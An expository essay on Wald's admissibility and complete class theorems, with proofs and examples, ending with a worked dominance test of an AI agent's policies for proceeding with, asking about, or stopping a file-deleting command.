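# Admissible decision rules and complete class theorems as tests of AI policies

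## What Wald's test compares: states, losses, risks and dominance

Statistical decision theory treats drawing a conclusion from data as choosing an action under uncertainty. Abraham Wald (1902–1950), a Hungarian-born mathematician at Columbia University in New York, developed it between 1939 and 1950. The theory compares decision rules, or policies, which assign an action, or probabilities over actions, to each possible observation. A policy is inadmissible, and is discarded, if some other available policy does at least as well whatever the unknown facts are, and better in at least one case. The remaining policies are admissible.

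The test applies to a policy regardless of who or what carries it out. Economists still apply it to clinicians choosing treatments, as Manski (2026) recommends in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*. An AI system that reads a request and then acts also has a policy in this sense.

### Two problems that Wald made into one

Harold Freeman's *Abraham Wald* (2008), in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, describes the two main bodies of theory in statistics when Wald turned to the subject around 1938. One looked for the best estimate of an unknown quantity, which meant one that was right on average and varied little from sample to sample. The other looked for the best test of a hypothesis, which meant one that rarely rejected a true hypothesis and often rejected a false one.

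Wald came to statistics from geometry, in which he took a doctorate in Vienna in 1931. His 1939 paper, according to the University of St Andrews' *Abraham Wald*, presented estimation and testing as simple special cases of one problem, that of choosing a rule that turns data into an action when the loss from the action depends on facts the data don't fully reveal. The paper already contained most of the later theory, though not always under its later names, as Schneeweiss (2005) points out in *Abraham Wald*.

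The older standards for judging statistical procedures are special cases of expected loss, as Wald (1950) shows in *Statistical Decision Functions*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict on a hypothesis and 0 for a right one, the expected loss of a test is its error probability. If the loss is the squared error of an estimate, the expected loss of an estimator that is right on average is its variance. If the loss is 1 when a confidence interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise, the expected loss is one minus the confidence level.

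Wald's wartime work made the choice to stop gathering data part of the policy. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how a US Navy captain complained in early 1943 that statisticians' designs for testing ordnance used far too many shells. By April Wald had a procedure for deciding after every shot whether to accept, reject or fire again. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theory of games as a book in 1944, and Wald saw that his statistician was playing such a game. Nature picks the facts and the statistician picks a policy, neither sees the other's choice, and the statistician bears the expected loss. Wald used the mathematics of games to prove his general theorems, beginning with those in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947), and collected the theory in his 1950 book.

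### The definitions

A *state*, written θ, is one way the unknown facts of the world could be. In one of Wald's examples, a buyer must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods, and the state is the share of defective units in it. The *observation* X is what the buyer sees before acting, here the results from a sample. The *actions* are accept and reject, and a policy δ assigns one of them (or a probability for each) to every possible observation.

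The *loss* L(θ, a) measures how bad action a is in state θ, and is utility with the sign reversed. Wald's buyer loses nothing by accepting a lot whose share of defective items is below some threshold, but the loss from accepting grows in proportion to any excess over that threshold. The loss from rejecting a good lot is larger the better the lot is.

The *risk* of a policy is its expected loss in one given state:

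R(θ, δ) = E[L(θ, δ(X))]

We compute the risk in state θ by holding θ fixed and averaging the losses from δ's actions after each possible observation, weighted by how likely that observation is in θ. Repeating this for every state gives a list of numbers, one per state, called the policy's *risk vector*. Brown (2000) recalls in *An Essay on Statistical Decision Theory* that holding θ fixed confused many early readers. The calculation gives the average loss the policy would have in each state, without assuming that the state stays the same from one case to the next.

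Policy δ′ *dominates* policy δ if R(θ, δ′) ≤ R(θ, δ) in every state and R(θ, δ′) < R(θ, δ) in at least one. A policy is *admissible* if no available policy dominates it.

Wald gives a statistical example in which dominance decides between two policies. The task is to judge, from nine readings drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and an unknown centre, whether the centre is below zero. One policy uses the sign of the average reading, and the other uses the sign of the middle reading. A wrong verdict carries a loss of 1, except in a neutral zone around zero, where either answer is acceptable. If the true centre is 0.5 and this lies outside the neutral zone, Wald's formulas give an error rate of about 7% for the average and about 11% for the middle reading. The average also has the lower error rate at every other centre outside the neutral zone, and inside it the two policies have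 equal losses. So anyone who accepts this set-up has no reason to use the middle reading, wherever they think the centre lies.

Risk is average loss, so a policy that loses a little every time can have the same risk as one that usually loses nothing but occasionally loses a lot. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, see no compelling reason to look only at the mean, and propose a stricter version of dominance that compares the whole distribution of losses in each state. The two versions give the same result when only two losses are possible in each state, as when an answer is either right or wrong. Otherwise their results can differ, and anyone who cares about rare disasters should either build that concern into the loss or use the stricter version.

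### Three ways to get to work

A small example from Simon Fraser University's *STAT 801 Lecture 24* shows both what the test can do and where it stops. A commuter does not know whether it will rain. There are two states, and three of the available policies have these losses:

| Policy | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 3 | 5 |
| Cycle | 8 | 0 |
| Stay home | 25 | 25 |

The commuter observes nothing before leaving, so each policy's risk is its loss. We can plot each policy as a point, with its risk in rain on the horizontal axis and its risk in sun on the vertical axis. Driving is at (3, 5), cycling at (8, 0), and staying home at (25, 25). A policy dominates any other that is directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right. Staying home is above and to the right of driving and cycling, so both dominate it, which rules it out.

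Wald's test can't rank driving against cycling. Driving is better by 5 in rain and cycling is better by 5 in sun, so their risks cross, and the test has no rate at which to trade a gain in one state against a loss in the other. This is the normal situation. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote that cases "in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

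Choosing between admissible policies requires a further principle. One option is to put a *prior* on the states, a probability distribution set before observing anything, and compare the policies' average risks, also called Bayes risks. If the chance of rain is p, driving has an average risk of 5 − 2p and cycling has an average risk of 8p, so cycling is better when p is below one half and driving is better when p is above it. The policy with the lowest average risk is *Bayes-optimal* for that prior. Wald rejected the idea that a statistician must have a prior, but in 1939 he justified using one because it "proves to be useful in deducing certain theorems" (quoted by Giocoli). Priors did prove very useful, because under suitable conditions the admissible policies are the Bayes-optimal ones or limits of them.

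Wald suggested the *minimax* rule for people without a prior. It picks the policy whose worst risk is smallest. The worst risk is 5 for driving and 8 for cycling, so minimax picks driving. A *mixture*, which picks a policy at random with fixed odds and then follows it, can have a smaller worst risk. Mixtures of driving and cycling lie on the straight line between their two points. Driving with probability 4/5 and cycling otherwise has a risk of exactly 4 in either weather.

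Minimax makes most sense against an opponent who wants you to lose, and Wald conceded that Nature can hardly have such a wish. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage objected that the rule depends only on worst cases. He proposed minimising the largest *regret* instead, meaning the gap between a policy's risk and the lowest loss possible in that state. Driving and cycling each have a largest regret of 5, and an even mixture of them lowers it to 2.5. Brown objects on practical grounds that, in problems such as estimating an unknown curve, minimax can give worse results on ordinary curves because it guards against absurdly wiggly ones that nobody expects to meet. The commuter can therefore get three different answers from three respectable principles. Manski and Tetenov are right that dropping inadmissible policies is uncontroversial and that there is no consensus on what to do next.

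### Why use it on a machine

Dominance is attractive for judging an AI system because it requires no probabilities over states, and those are hard to estimate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), performance on benchmarks does not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world, and testing before release cannot anticipate every way it may fail. An evaluator who has to estimate how often each kind of situation will arise in deployment is often guessing, and a developer with a commercial interest in the result can choose different estimates.

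A dominance verdict holds despite that disagreement. A dominating policy has no higher risk than its rival in any state, so no set of probabilities can make its average risk higher. With finitely many states, any *full-support prior* (one that gives every state a probability above zero) makes its average risk strictly lower. The optimist and the pessimist can keep their forecasts and still agree to reject the dominated policy. Lecture notes from the University of Bristol add the proviso that the two policies must be equal in every other respect, so if the dominating policy costs ten times as much to run, the loss should include that cost.

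The test needs two things, and the first is a loss for each state. Ronald Fisher, the most prominent statistician of the time, rejected this requirement, insisting that scientific inference should not assign a numerical loss to mistakes. Wald accepted that the numbers can be hard to set, especially when the action is to accept a scientific hypothesis, and offered a fallback in which every action is either right or wrong. With AI agents, somebody will have to set the losses anyway. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on assessing changes to such agents, argues that insurers, certifiers, the people who approve deployments and the courts that allocate liability need a stated loss before the agent acts.

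Dominance compares rules one state at a time, so it doesn't require weighing a loss in rain against a loss in sun. Doubling all the losses in one state, or adding 100 to each of them, doesn't change which rules dominate which.

The test is much more sensitive to which states are on the list. Without sun, driving dominates cycling. If we add a flood in which every trip to work has a loss of 40 and staying home still has a loss of 25, staying home becomes admissible. Dominitz and Manski make the general point that the test wrongly rejects actions when the list is too short and wrongly keeps others when it includes unrealistic states.

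The other requirement is a list of alternatives, because a policy is inadmissible only relative to other available policies. The Simon Fraser commuter could also take public transport, with a loss of 5 in rain and 2 in sun. Neither driving, cycling nor any mixture of the two dominates public transport, because their risks in rain and sun always add up to 8, while those of public transport add up to 7. Suppose the commuter can also check a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either weather, and drives if it predicts rain and cycles if it predicts sun. This policy's risk is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 8 = 4 in rain and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1 in sun. It therefore dominates public transport, but an evaluator who had not thought of it would pass public transport as admissible.

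Passing is therefore only weak evidence that a rule is good. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers 7 can be admissible, because no other estimator has lower risk when the true value is 7. Failing is more informative, because it means that a specific available rule had risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one, under the stated loss.

Which policies are dominated depends on whose losses are used. A commuter who hates the office might assign staying home a loss of 1 in any weather. Staying home, the only policy that was ruled out earlier, would then dominate driving. People who judge a general-purpose AI system disagree about its losses at least as much as commuters do, and usually nobody has specified a utility function for it. It is therefore unclear how much of its behaviour dominance can still rule out.

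## What complete class theorems prove, and under which conditions

A set of policies is a *complete class* if every available policy outside it is dominated by some policy inside it. Someone who accepts the losses and the list of states can search within a complete class and ignore everything else. The set of all available policies is trivially complete because nothing lies outside it, so the useful theorems describe smaller classes. A *minimal complete class* is one that stops being complete if we remove any policy from it. Every complete class contains all the admissible policies, because nothing dominates them, and a minimal complete class contains only those policies.

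For the commuter who can drive, cycle or stay home, the minimal complete class consists of driving, cycling and all the mixtures of the two. If the commuter owns a red bicycle and an equally good blue one, cycling has the same risk vector on either, so neither choice dominates the other and a complete class must contain both. A class is *essentially complete* if, for every policy outside it, some policy inside has risk at least as low in every state. Such a class needs to include only one of the two bicycles.

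A complete class theorem identifies such a class by a property other than dominance. In 1947 Wald proved that, under "some weak conditions", the policies that are Bayes-optimal for at least one prior form an essentially complete class. Under those conditions, a commuter who has no opinion about the weather and only wants to avoid dominated policies loses nothing by choosing as if they had one. The conditions fail in some problems, and then the result can fail too.

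### The proof for finitely many states

If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, then every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Under this condition, there are also finitely many *pure* policies, meaning policies that never randomise. For example, with three possible observations and two actions, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The proof below follows *Complete Class*, a LessWrong post by abramdemski (2018).

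A mixed policy that follows δ₁ with probability q and δ₂ otherwise has risk qR(θ, δ₁) + (1 − q)R(θ, δ₂) in each state θ, so its risk vector lies on the line segment between the risk vectors of δ₁ and δ₂. The set S of all achievable risk vectors is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

Next, take an admissible policy with risk vector r, and let Q be the set of all points that are no higher than r in any state and lower in at least one. A policy with its risk vector in Q would dominate the admissible policy, so no point of Q is achievable, and Q and S do not overlap. Q is also convex.

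Whenever two convex sets do not overlap, we can put a flat surface between them (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three). This is the separating hyperplane theorem. In symbols, there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, one per state and not all zero, such that

w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ ≤ w₁s₁ + … + wₖsₖ

for every x in Q and every s in S. These weights are the surface's *normal*, the direction at right angles to it.

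None of the weights can be negative. If w₁ were negative, we could choose points of Q with lower and lower first coordinates, and the left side would grow until it exceeded the right. Dividing the weights by their sum therefore gives nonnegative numbers π₁, …, πₖ that add up to one, so they form a prior π. Points of Q come as close to r as we like, so the inequality also holds with r on the left. The left side is then the admissible policy's average risk under π, and the right side is any rival's. No rival has a lower average, so the admissible policy is Bayes-optimal for π.

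Rougier's *Statistical Decision Theory* (2017) draws the two-state case. For a given prior, all points with the same average risk lie on a line of slope −π₁/(1 − π₁). If we slide this line up from below the achievable set, the first point it touches is Bayes-optimal. In the commuter's problem, the edge from driving (3, 5) to cycling (8, 0) has slope −1, so the line for even odds of rain touches the whole edge. Every mixture of driving and cycling has an average risk of 4 under those odds, including the minimax mixture, which is to drive four times in five.

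The commuter might have found that mixture without thinking about the chance of rain. The prior in the theorem comes from the slope of the boundary, and it need not play any part in how someone arrived at the policy. A commenter on the post, jessicata, made this point about bargaining, where a procedure can reach an outcome that maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities even though nobody used those weights to find it.

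### A policy that no prior supports

An example from abramdemski shows how much work the mixtures do. It uses utilities, so higher numbers are better, and there are two states:

| Policy | Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 1 |

If state 1 has probability p, the average utilities are 10 − 9p for A, 2 for B and 1 + 9p for C. The averages for A and C add up to 11, so the higher one is at least 5.5, and B is never the best choice under any prior. Yet neither A nor C dominates B, because A is worse than B in state 1 and C is worse than B in state 2.

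Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and C is worth 5.5 in both states and therefore dominates B. So does any mixture that picks A with a probability between 1/9 and 8/9. For an agent that cannot randomise, B would be admissible even though no prior supports it.

The example also illustrates a warning from Rougier. A is admissible and B is not, but that doesn't make A better than B or mean that someone using B should switch to A. Statisticians who use an inadmissible rule can reply that nobody has yet found the rule that dominates it. Rougier accepts this logic but advises statisticians not to raise it with their clients.

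The proof derives a prior, but it assumes the chance of each observation in each state and the odds in a mixture. abramdemski removes the chances of observations by splitting up the states so that each state determines the observation. For example, "the temperature is zero and the thermometer wrongly reads one" becomes a state of its own. The odds in a mixture are harder to remove. The post sketches a way to do it by making the coin tosses that decide the mixture part of the state, but the sketch relies on a further theorem about preferences and leaves out the details.

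The proof also works if the coordinates are people instead of states, with each person's utility replacing the utility in each state. If no available choice would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off, the same argument shows that the current choice maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. This is close to the economist John Harsanyi's theorem in support of utilitarianism, though the weights need not be equal.

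### Priors that leave out a state

The converse is easier to prove. A policy that dominates another has a lower average risk under any full-support prior, so no policy can dominate one that is Bayes-optimal for such a prior.

The argument fails if the prior gives some state a weight of zero. Suppose a commuter is certain that it will rain and can drive by two routes. Both have a loss of 3 in rain, but in sun the usual route has a loss of 5 and the other has a loss of 6. Both routes are optimal for this prior, but the second is inadmissible because the usual route dominates it. A policy that is the only optimal one for its prior is admissible even if the prior contains zeros, because any policy that dominated it would also be optimal.

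It is tempting to combine the two directions and conclude that a policy is admissible exactly when it is Bayes-optimal for some full-support prior. abramdemski's post originally made this claim, and jessicata refuted it in the comments. Suppose a forecaster must state a probability p that a coin will land heads. The loss is (1 − p)² if it lands heads and p² if it lands tails, so the two states are heads and tails. Always predicting 0 is admissible, like the estimator that always answers 7, because no other policy matches its loss of zero in tails. But suppose the prior gives heads a probability h. Switching from 0 to p then lowers the average loss by

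h(2p − p²) − (1 − h)p² = p(2h − p).

This is positive for every p between 0 and 2h and greatest at p = h. So for any positive h, however small, predicting h is better than predicting 0, and predicting 0 is optimal only if the prior gives heads zero probability.

The mistake was to treat the inequality in the separating hyperplane theorem as strict. The theorem allows a hyperplane parallel to one of the axes, in which case one of the weights is zero. abramdemski accepted the correction and edited the post, but wondered whether the stronger claim might still hold with finitely many actions, which it does. Rougier states the stronger claim for finitely many states without limiting the number of actions, and the coin example shows that this version is too strong.

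When the actions are finite, predicting 0 can be optimal even for a prior with full support. If the forecaster has to answer in whole percentages, the smallest step away from 0 is 1%, which is an improvement only if h, the prior's probability of heads, is above 0.5%. Predicting 0 is therefore optimal for a full-support prior that gives heads a 0.3% chance. A forecaster who can choose any number can improve on 0 whenever h is positive, by taking a small enough step.

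In general, finitely many pure policies make the achievable set a *polytope*, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners. Take an admissible point r of a polytope S, and look for the achievable point s that saves the most in total, r₁ − s₁ + … + rₖ − sₖ, while being no higher than r in any state. Since r is admissible, the largest possible saving is zero. This search is a linear programme, so by the duality theorem for such programmes there is a finite price λᵢ ≥ 0 for each state i with the following property. Even if we let s exceed r in some states and charge λᵢ for each unit of excess (and pay λᵢ for each unit by which s falls short), no achievable s comes out ahead. Rearranged, this is

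(1 + λ₁)r₁ + … + (1 + λₖ)rₖ ≤ (1 + λ₁)s₁ + … + (1 + λₖ)sₖ

for every s in S. Each weight is at least 1, so dividing by their sum gives a full-support prior for which r is optimal.

In the coin example, no finite weight on the loss in tails, relative to the loss in heads, makes a forecast of 0 optimal. Moving the forecast from 0 to a small p reduces the loss in heads by almost 2p and raises the loss in tails by only p², so the reduction in heads is about 2/p for each unit of extra loss in tails. This ratio grows without limit as p shrinks. On a graph of the two losses, the boundary of the achievable set becomes parallel to an axis at the point where the forecast is 0.

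Kenneth Arrow, Edward Barankin and David Blackwell proved in 1953 that every admissible point in a polytope is optimal for some full-support prior. In other closed and bounded convex sets, an admissible point may not be optimal for any such prior, but it is always a limit of points that are. The forecast of 0, for example, is the limit of the forecasts 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each of which is optimal for a full-support prior. Peleg (1972), in *Topological properties of the efficient point set*, gave a new proof of the theorem. Mathematicians are still working out how far it extends to infinitely many dimensions, which is the subject of *ABB theorems* (2024).

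Under squared loss, an evaluator who applies Wald's test must therefore pass a system that reports a zero chance of an accident in every situation, as long as the list of states includes an accident-free one in which every other report does worse.

### Infinitely many states

Statisticians usually face infinitely many states, because an unknown quantity such as an average can take any value in some range. The link between admissible and Bayes-optimal policies then needs extra conditions, usually compactness and continuity.

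A set of numbers, or of points in ordinary space, is *compact* if it is closed and bounded. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) gives a small example of what can happen without compactness. There is one state, the action is any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss equals the number chosen. Halving the number always lowers the loss, so every policy is inadmissible. The set of admissible policies is therefore empty and can't be a complete class. If 0 were also available, it would be the best choice, and the admissible policies would form a complete class.

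Continuity means that a small change in the state makes only a small change in a policy's risk. In another of their examples, the states are the numbers from 0 to 1. A coin lands heads with probability t in state t, except that in state 0 it always lands heads. The statistician sees one toss and estimates the probability of heads, with squared error as the loss. Always answering 0 is admissible, because any rival must give a positive answer after at least one of the two results, and then it has the higher risk when t is close enough to 0. But no prior makes 0 optimal. The unique best answer under any prior is the average probability of heads given the toss, which is positive because the probability is positive in every state. The prior for jessicata's coin had to leave out a state, whereas this example lacks the state that would justify the answer, a coin that never lands heads.

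Most of the finite theorem still holds when the set of states is compact and every policy's risk is continuous. Duanmu and Roy call a policy *extended admissible* if no rival beats it in every state by at least some fixed margin, a weaker test that every admissible policy passes. They prove that under these two conditions, the extended admissible policies are exactly the Bayes-optimal ones. They make no further assumptions about the loss or the data, whereas Wald made several.

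Continuity also makes the converse hold when the range of states is continuous. A prior over such a range usually gives each single state zero probability, so "full support" has to mean that every small neighbourhood of a state has positive probability. If a rival rule has lower risk in one state, continuity ensures that it also has lower risk in nearby states, and the prior gives those states positive probability.

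Many ordinary problems fail these conditions. Suppose the state is an unknown mean that can be any real number, and we have one reading of it with bell-curve noise of variance 1. The usual estimate is the reading itself, which is admissible and has an expected squared error of 1 whatever the mean is. The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows that, for a bell-curve prior centred on zero with variance A, the Bayes-optimal estimate is the reading multiplied by A/(A + 1), and its average risk is also A/(A + 1). When A = 1, the optimal estimate is half the reading, and its average risk is half that of the usual estimate. When A = 99, it is 0.99 times the reading, and its average risk is only 0.01 lower than the usual estimate's. As A grows, the optimal estimate approaches the usual one, but no prior makes the usual estimate itself optimal.

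Wald introduced a wider notion to cover such cases. A policy is *extended Bayes* if, for any margin we name, however small, there is a prior under which its average risk is within that margin of the best possible. The usual estimate qualifies, since the margin 1/(A + 1) can be as small as we like. Duanmu and Roy survey theorems that use this notion and others like it:

| Main conditions | Result |
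|---|---|
| Compact sets of states and actions; losses and chances of observations vary continuously; each prior has only one Bayes-optimal policy | The Bayes-optimal policies are all admissible and form an essentially complete class |
| Compact set of policies; in each state, a limit of policies has risk no higher than the limit of their risks | The extended Bayes policies form an essentially complete class |
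| Every observation is possible in every state; the actions form a closed convex set; the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without limit | Every admissible policy is a limit of Bayes-optimal policies, each for a prior on finitely many states |
| The observations follow an exponential family (bell curves are one); the loss is continuous, strictly convex in the action and grows without limit | Every admissible estimator is optimal for a measure over states whose total weight may be infinite |
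| Bounded loss; mixtures are available | The extended admissible policies are exactly those that are optimal for a finitely additive prior |

The last two rows use a broader definition of a prior. An *improper* prior has infinite total weight. One example is the uniform distribution over the whole number line, for which the usual estimate of a single mean is optimal. A *finitely additive* prior has a total weight of one but obeys the addition rule only for finitely many events at a time. Both kinds of prior can give odd results. Under a finitely additive prior, for example, an event can have a probability above one half given each possible observation but below one half overall.

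### When a limit of Bayes-optimal policies is inadmissible

A class that includes limits of Bayes rules can also include inadmissible rules. Charles Stein proved in the 1950s that one such limit, a very common estimation method, is inadmissible. *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (James and Stein, 1961) gave an explicit formula for a better estimator.

Suppose there are N unknown means instead of one. We observe each mean once, with independent bell-curve noise of variance 1, and the loss is the sum of the N squared errors. The usual estimate reports the readings as they are, and its risk is N whatever the means are. It is a limit of Bayes-optimal estimates for the same reason as before. With a bell-curve prior of variance A on each mean, the best estimate multiplies every reading by A/(A + 1), and the usual estimate's average risk is higher by N/(A + 1), which shrinks to zero as A grows.

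The James–Stein estimate multiplies every reading by the same factor

1 − (N − 2)/T,

where T is the sum of the squared readings. If the readings are large, the factor is close to 1 and hardly changes them. If they are small, it pulls them strongly towards zero.

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has a short proof that this is better for three or more means. For any estimate m that depends smoothly enough on the readings z, the risk is

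E[Σ(zᵢ − mᵢ)²] − N + 2 E[Σ ∂mᵢ/∂zᵢ].

The last term comes from integrating by parts with the formula for the bell curve, and it measures how strongly each estimate responds to its own reading. For the usual estimate the first term is zero and each derivative is 1, which gives a risk of 0 − N + 2N = N. For the James–Stein estimate, the squared distance from the readings is (N − 2)²/T, and the derivatives add up to N − (N − 2)²/T. Its risk is therefore

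N − E[(N − 2)²/T].

The subtracted term is positive whenever N is at least 3, whatever the true means are, so the James–Stein estimate dominates the usual one. The improvement is greatest when all the means are zero. The expected value of 1/T is then 1/(N − 2), which reduces the risk to 2. With ten means, for example, the usual estimate has a risk of 10 and the James–Stein estimate has a risk of 2. As the means move away from zero, the James–Stein estimate's risk rises towards 10 without reaching it.

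With one or two means, the usual estimate is admissible. Blyth's method shows why the number of means, N, matters. Suppose some rival dominated the usual estimate. By continuity, its risk would be lower by at least some fixed amount throughout a small region of possible means. Under a bell-curve prior with variance A, the probability of that region shrinks in proportion to A^(−N/2) as A grows, so the rival's average risk would be lower by at least a constant times A^(−N/2). But no estimate can lower the average risk by more than N/(A + 1). With one mean, 1/√A shrinks more slowly than 1/(A + 1), so for large enough A the rival's improvement would have to exceed this maximum, which is impossible. With three or more means, the required improvement shrinks faster than the maximum, so the argument does not rule out a rival. With two means, both shrink at the same rate, and James and Stein had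 to use more elaborate priors to prove admissibility.

An estimate can be arbitrarily close to optimal for a sequence of priors and still be inadmissible. The James–Stein estimate is also inadmissible, as James and Stein pointed out, although they doubted that any estimate that treats all directions alike could be much better. Some of their colleagues suspected that the usual estimate's inadmissibility depended on an unbounded loss. James and Stein answered with a similar estimate that dominates the usual one for a family of losses that includes bounded ones.

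The James–Stein result depends on adding up the errors across all the means. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with ten means, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over a thousand runs, the average total squared error was 10.12 for the usual estimate and 8.13 for James–Stein. But for the tenth mean alone, the error rose from 1.08 to 2.04, because James–Stein pulled an unusual value towards the others. If the loss counts only the error on the tenth mean, James–Stein does not dominate the usual estimate. The chapter gives this as a reason why statisticians still mostly use the usual estimate.

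### Priors with infinitesimal weights

All these theorems for infinite problems rely on conditions that can fail. Duanmu and Roy avoid these conditions by changing the number system. They use nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic that extends the real numbers with *infinitesimals*, positive numbers smaller than every positive real number. The same basic rules of arithmetic hold in the enlarged system, which also contains infinite sets that behave in many ways like finite ones. One such set can include every state of the original problem. The separating hyperplane argument then works much as it does for finitely many states and produces a prior whose weights may be infinitesimal.

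They prove that a policy with finite risks is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior of this kind, its average risk is within an infinitesimal of the best. The usual estimate of a normal mean meets this condition with a normal prior of infinite variance. The usual estimate of three or more normal means also meets it but is inadmissible, so the condition is too weak to single out the admissible policies.

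*Admissibility Is Bayes Optimality with Infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) closed that gap. If mixtures are available, a policy is admissible exactly when it is optimal among the ordinary policies for some prior that gives every state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. This result requires neither compactness nor continuity. The proof uses the polytope theorem. If a policy is admissible compared with finitely many others and their mixtures, then finitely many states are enough to show it, and we already know that a full-support prior exists for a finite problem. Nonstandard analysis extends this to the infinite problem.

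The forecaster who always predicts 0 fits this theorem. Give heads an infinitesimal probability h. The gain from predicting p instead of 0 is still p(2h − p), which is negative for every positive real number p because p is larger than 2h. Predicting h would be better than predicting 0, but the forecaster can't report h because it isn't a real number. So 0 is the best real-valued forecast under a prior that gives both states positive probability.

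Duanmu and colleagues also applied the method to the Graybill–Deal estimator, which estimates the common mean of two sets of measurements with different, unknown amounts of noise. It gives more weight to the set that looks less noisy. Whether it is admissible in general remains open, but they used an infinitesimal prior to show that no estimator in a certain class of unbiased estimators dominates it. They could write that prior down explicitly, whereas their general theorem guarantees only that a suitable prior exists.

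## How to set up and run a dominance test on an AI system

To run Wald's test on an AI system, an evaluator first lists the states, specifies what the system observes, lists the alternative policies, and assigns losses. These four steps require judgement, and a bad choice at any of them can change the result. The evaluator then computes the risk vectors and looks for a policy or mixture that dominates the one under test. Kempthorne (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Framework*, uses the same components to teach the subject at MIT.

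In this section's example, an AI agent is about to run a command that deletes some of a company's files. The command is either safe or harmful. An automatic check first flags or clears it, and the agent then proceeds, asks a human, or stops.

### States

A state has to be specific enough to determine the loss from each action and the chance of each observation. The example has two states, safe and harmful. An evaluator could use a longer list, with separate states for commands that delete an old log and commands that wipe the customer database.

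The list is probably too coarse if two careful people fill in different losses because they pictured different cases, or if the check's error rate depends on which test commands the evaluator collected. Suppose the check flags 95% of clumsy harmful commands but only 50% of disguised ones. It flags 80% of harmful commands overall only if two thirds of them are clumsy. An evaluator who uses the 80% figure is therefore assuming a prior over the two kinds of command, although the test is supposed to need no priors.

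The list of states can also be so long that bad policies pass the test. A policy of asking before running commands the check has cleared and running flagged ones without asking is terrible, but it becomes admissible if the list includes states in which someone has set up the check to give reversed results.

### Observations

Next, the evaluator needs the probability of each observation in each state. Here the check flags 80% of harmful commands and 10% of safe ones. A real agent also reads the command, the file names and the user's earlier messages. The evaluator can reduce all this to a coarse summary such as the flag, or keep the full input and average over it by running the agent many times.

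All the policies must use the same information. A rival that had access to whether each command was harmful would proceed with the safe ones and stop the harmful ones. Its risk would be zero in both states, so it would dominate every real policy. If every real policy fails the test, one of the rivals probably uses information that the system lacks.

We can sometimes tell that one check is better than another without knowing the losses. The Blackwell–Sherman–Stein theorem states that one source of information is at least as good as another for every loss and every prior exactly when we can reproduce the second by adding noise to the first. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) gives a streamlined proof. A check that flags 90% of harmful commands and 5% of safe ones is better than ours in this sense. If we randomly ignore about 12% of its flags and randomly flag about 6% of the commands it clears,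 we get the error rates of our check. A check that flags 95% of harmful commands and 20% of safe ones is neither better nor worse than ours in this sense, because we can't reproduce either check by adding noise to the other.

### Alternatives

With three actions and two observations, there are 3 × 3 = 9 pure policies, few enough to list. With ten observations, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Instead of listing every policy, an evaluator of a large system can compare the system with earlier versions, with the same model under different instructions, or with a simple hand-written rule.

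The list of rival policies should include only those that somebody could run. Van Rooyen notes that admissible algorithms may be hard to implement and that the theory does not account for this. A system should not count as failing the test if the only rival that dominates it needs a year of computing time per command.

A missing rival policy is hard to notice because the test results can still look normal. It helps to include a policy that should fail, such as one that stops cleared commands and proceeds with flagged ones. If this policy passes, the evaluator may have left out its obvious rivals or entered an error rate the wrong way round.

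The evaluator also has to decide whether mixtures count as available, since an operator may want the agent to do the same thing every time.

### Losses

The example uses these losses:

| Action | Safe command | Harmful command |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 |
| Ask a human | 5 | 5 |
| Stop | 20 | 0 |

Stopping a safe command delays someone's work. Asking a human takes up their time whether or not the command is safe. We assume for now that the human always judges correctly.

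The two columns can use different units. Each column must show how far apart the actions are, not just how they rank, because a policy's risk is an average and depends on those distances.

A common mistake is to count a probability twice. An evaluator might enter a loss of 20 instead of 100 for proceeding with a harmful command because the check catches most such commands, then multiply by the check's error rate when computing the risk. Each loss should describe the result of a given action in a given state. If one action has the lowest loss in every state, always taking it also has the lowest possible risk in every state, which leaves no trade-off to test. The evaluator has probably left out one of that action's drawbacks.

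### The nine risk vectors

We write each policy as a pair, with the action after a clear result first and the action after a flag second. Take (proceed, stop). On safe commands, it stops the 10% that the check flags, so its risk is 0.1 × 20 = 2. On harmful commands, it proceeds with the 20% that the check misses, so its risk is 0.2 × 100 = 20. The same calculation for the other eight gives:

| Policy (if clear, if flagged) | Risk if safe | Risk if harmful | Result |
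|---|---|---|---|
| (proceed, proceed) | 0 | 100 | Admissible |
| (proceed, ask) | 0.5 | 24 | Admissible |
| (proceed, stop) | 2 | 20 | Dominated by a mixture |
| (ask, proceed) | 4.5 | 81 | Dominated by (proceed, ask) |
| (ask, ask) | 5 | 5 | Admissible |
| (ask, stop) | 6.5 | 1 | Admissible |
| (stop, proceed) | 18 | 80 | Dominated by (proceed, ask) |
| (stop, ask) | 18.5 | 4 | Dominated by (ask, stop) |
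| (stop, stop) | 20 | 0 | Admissible |

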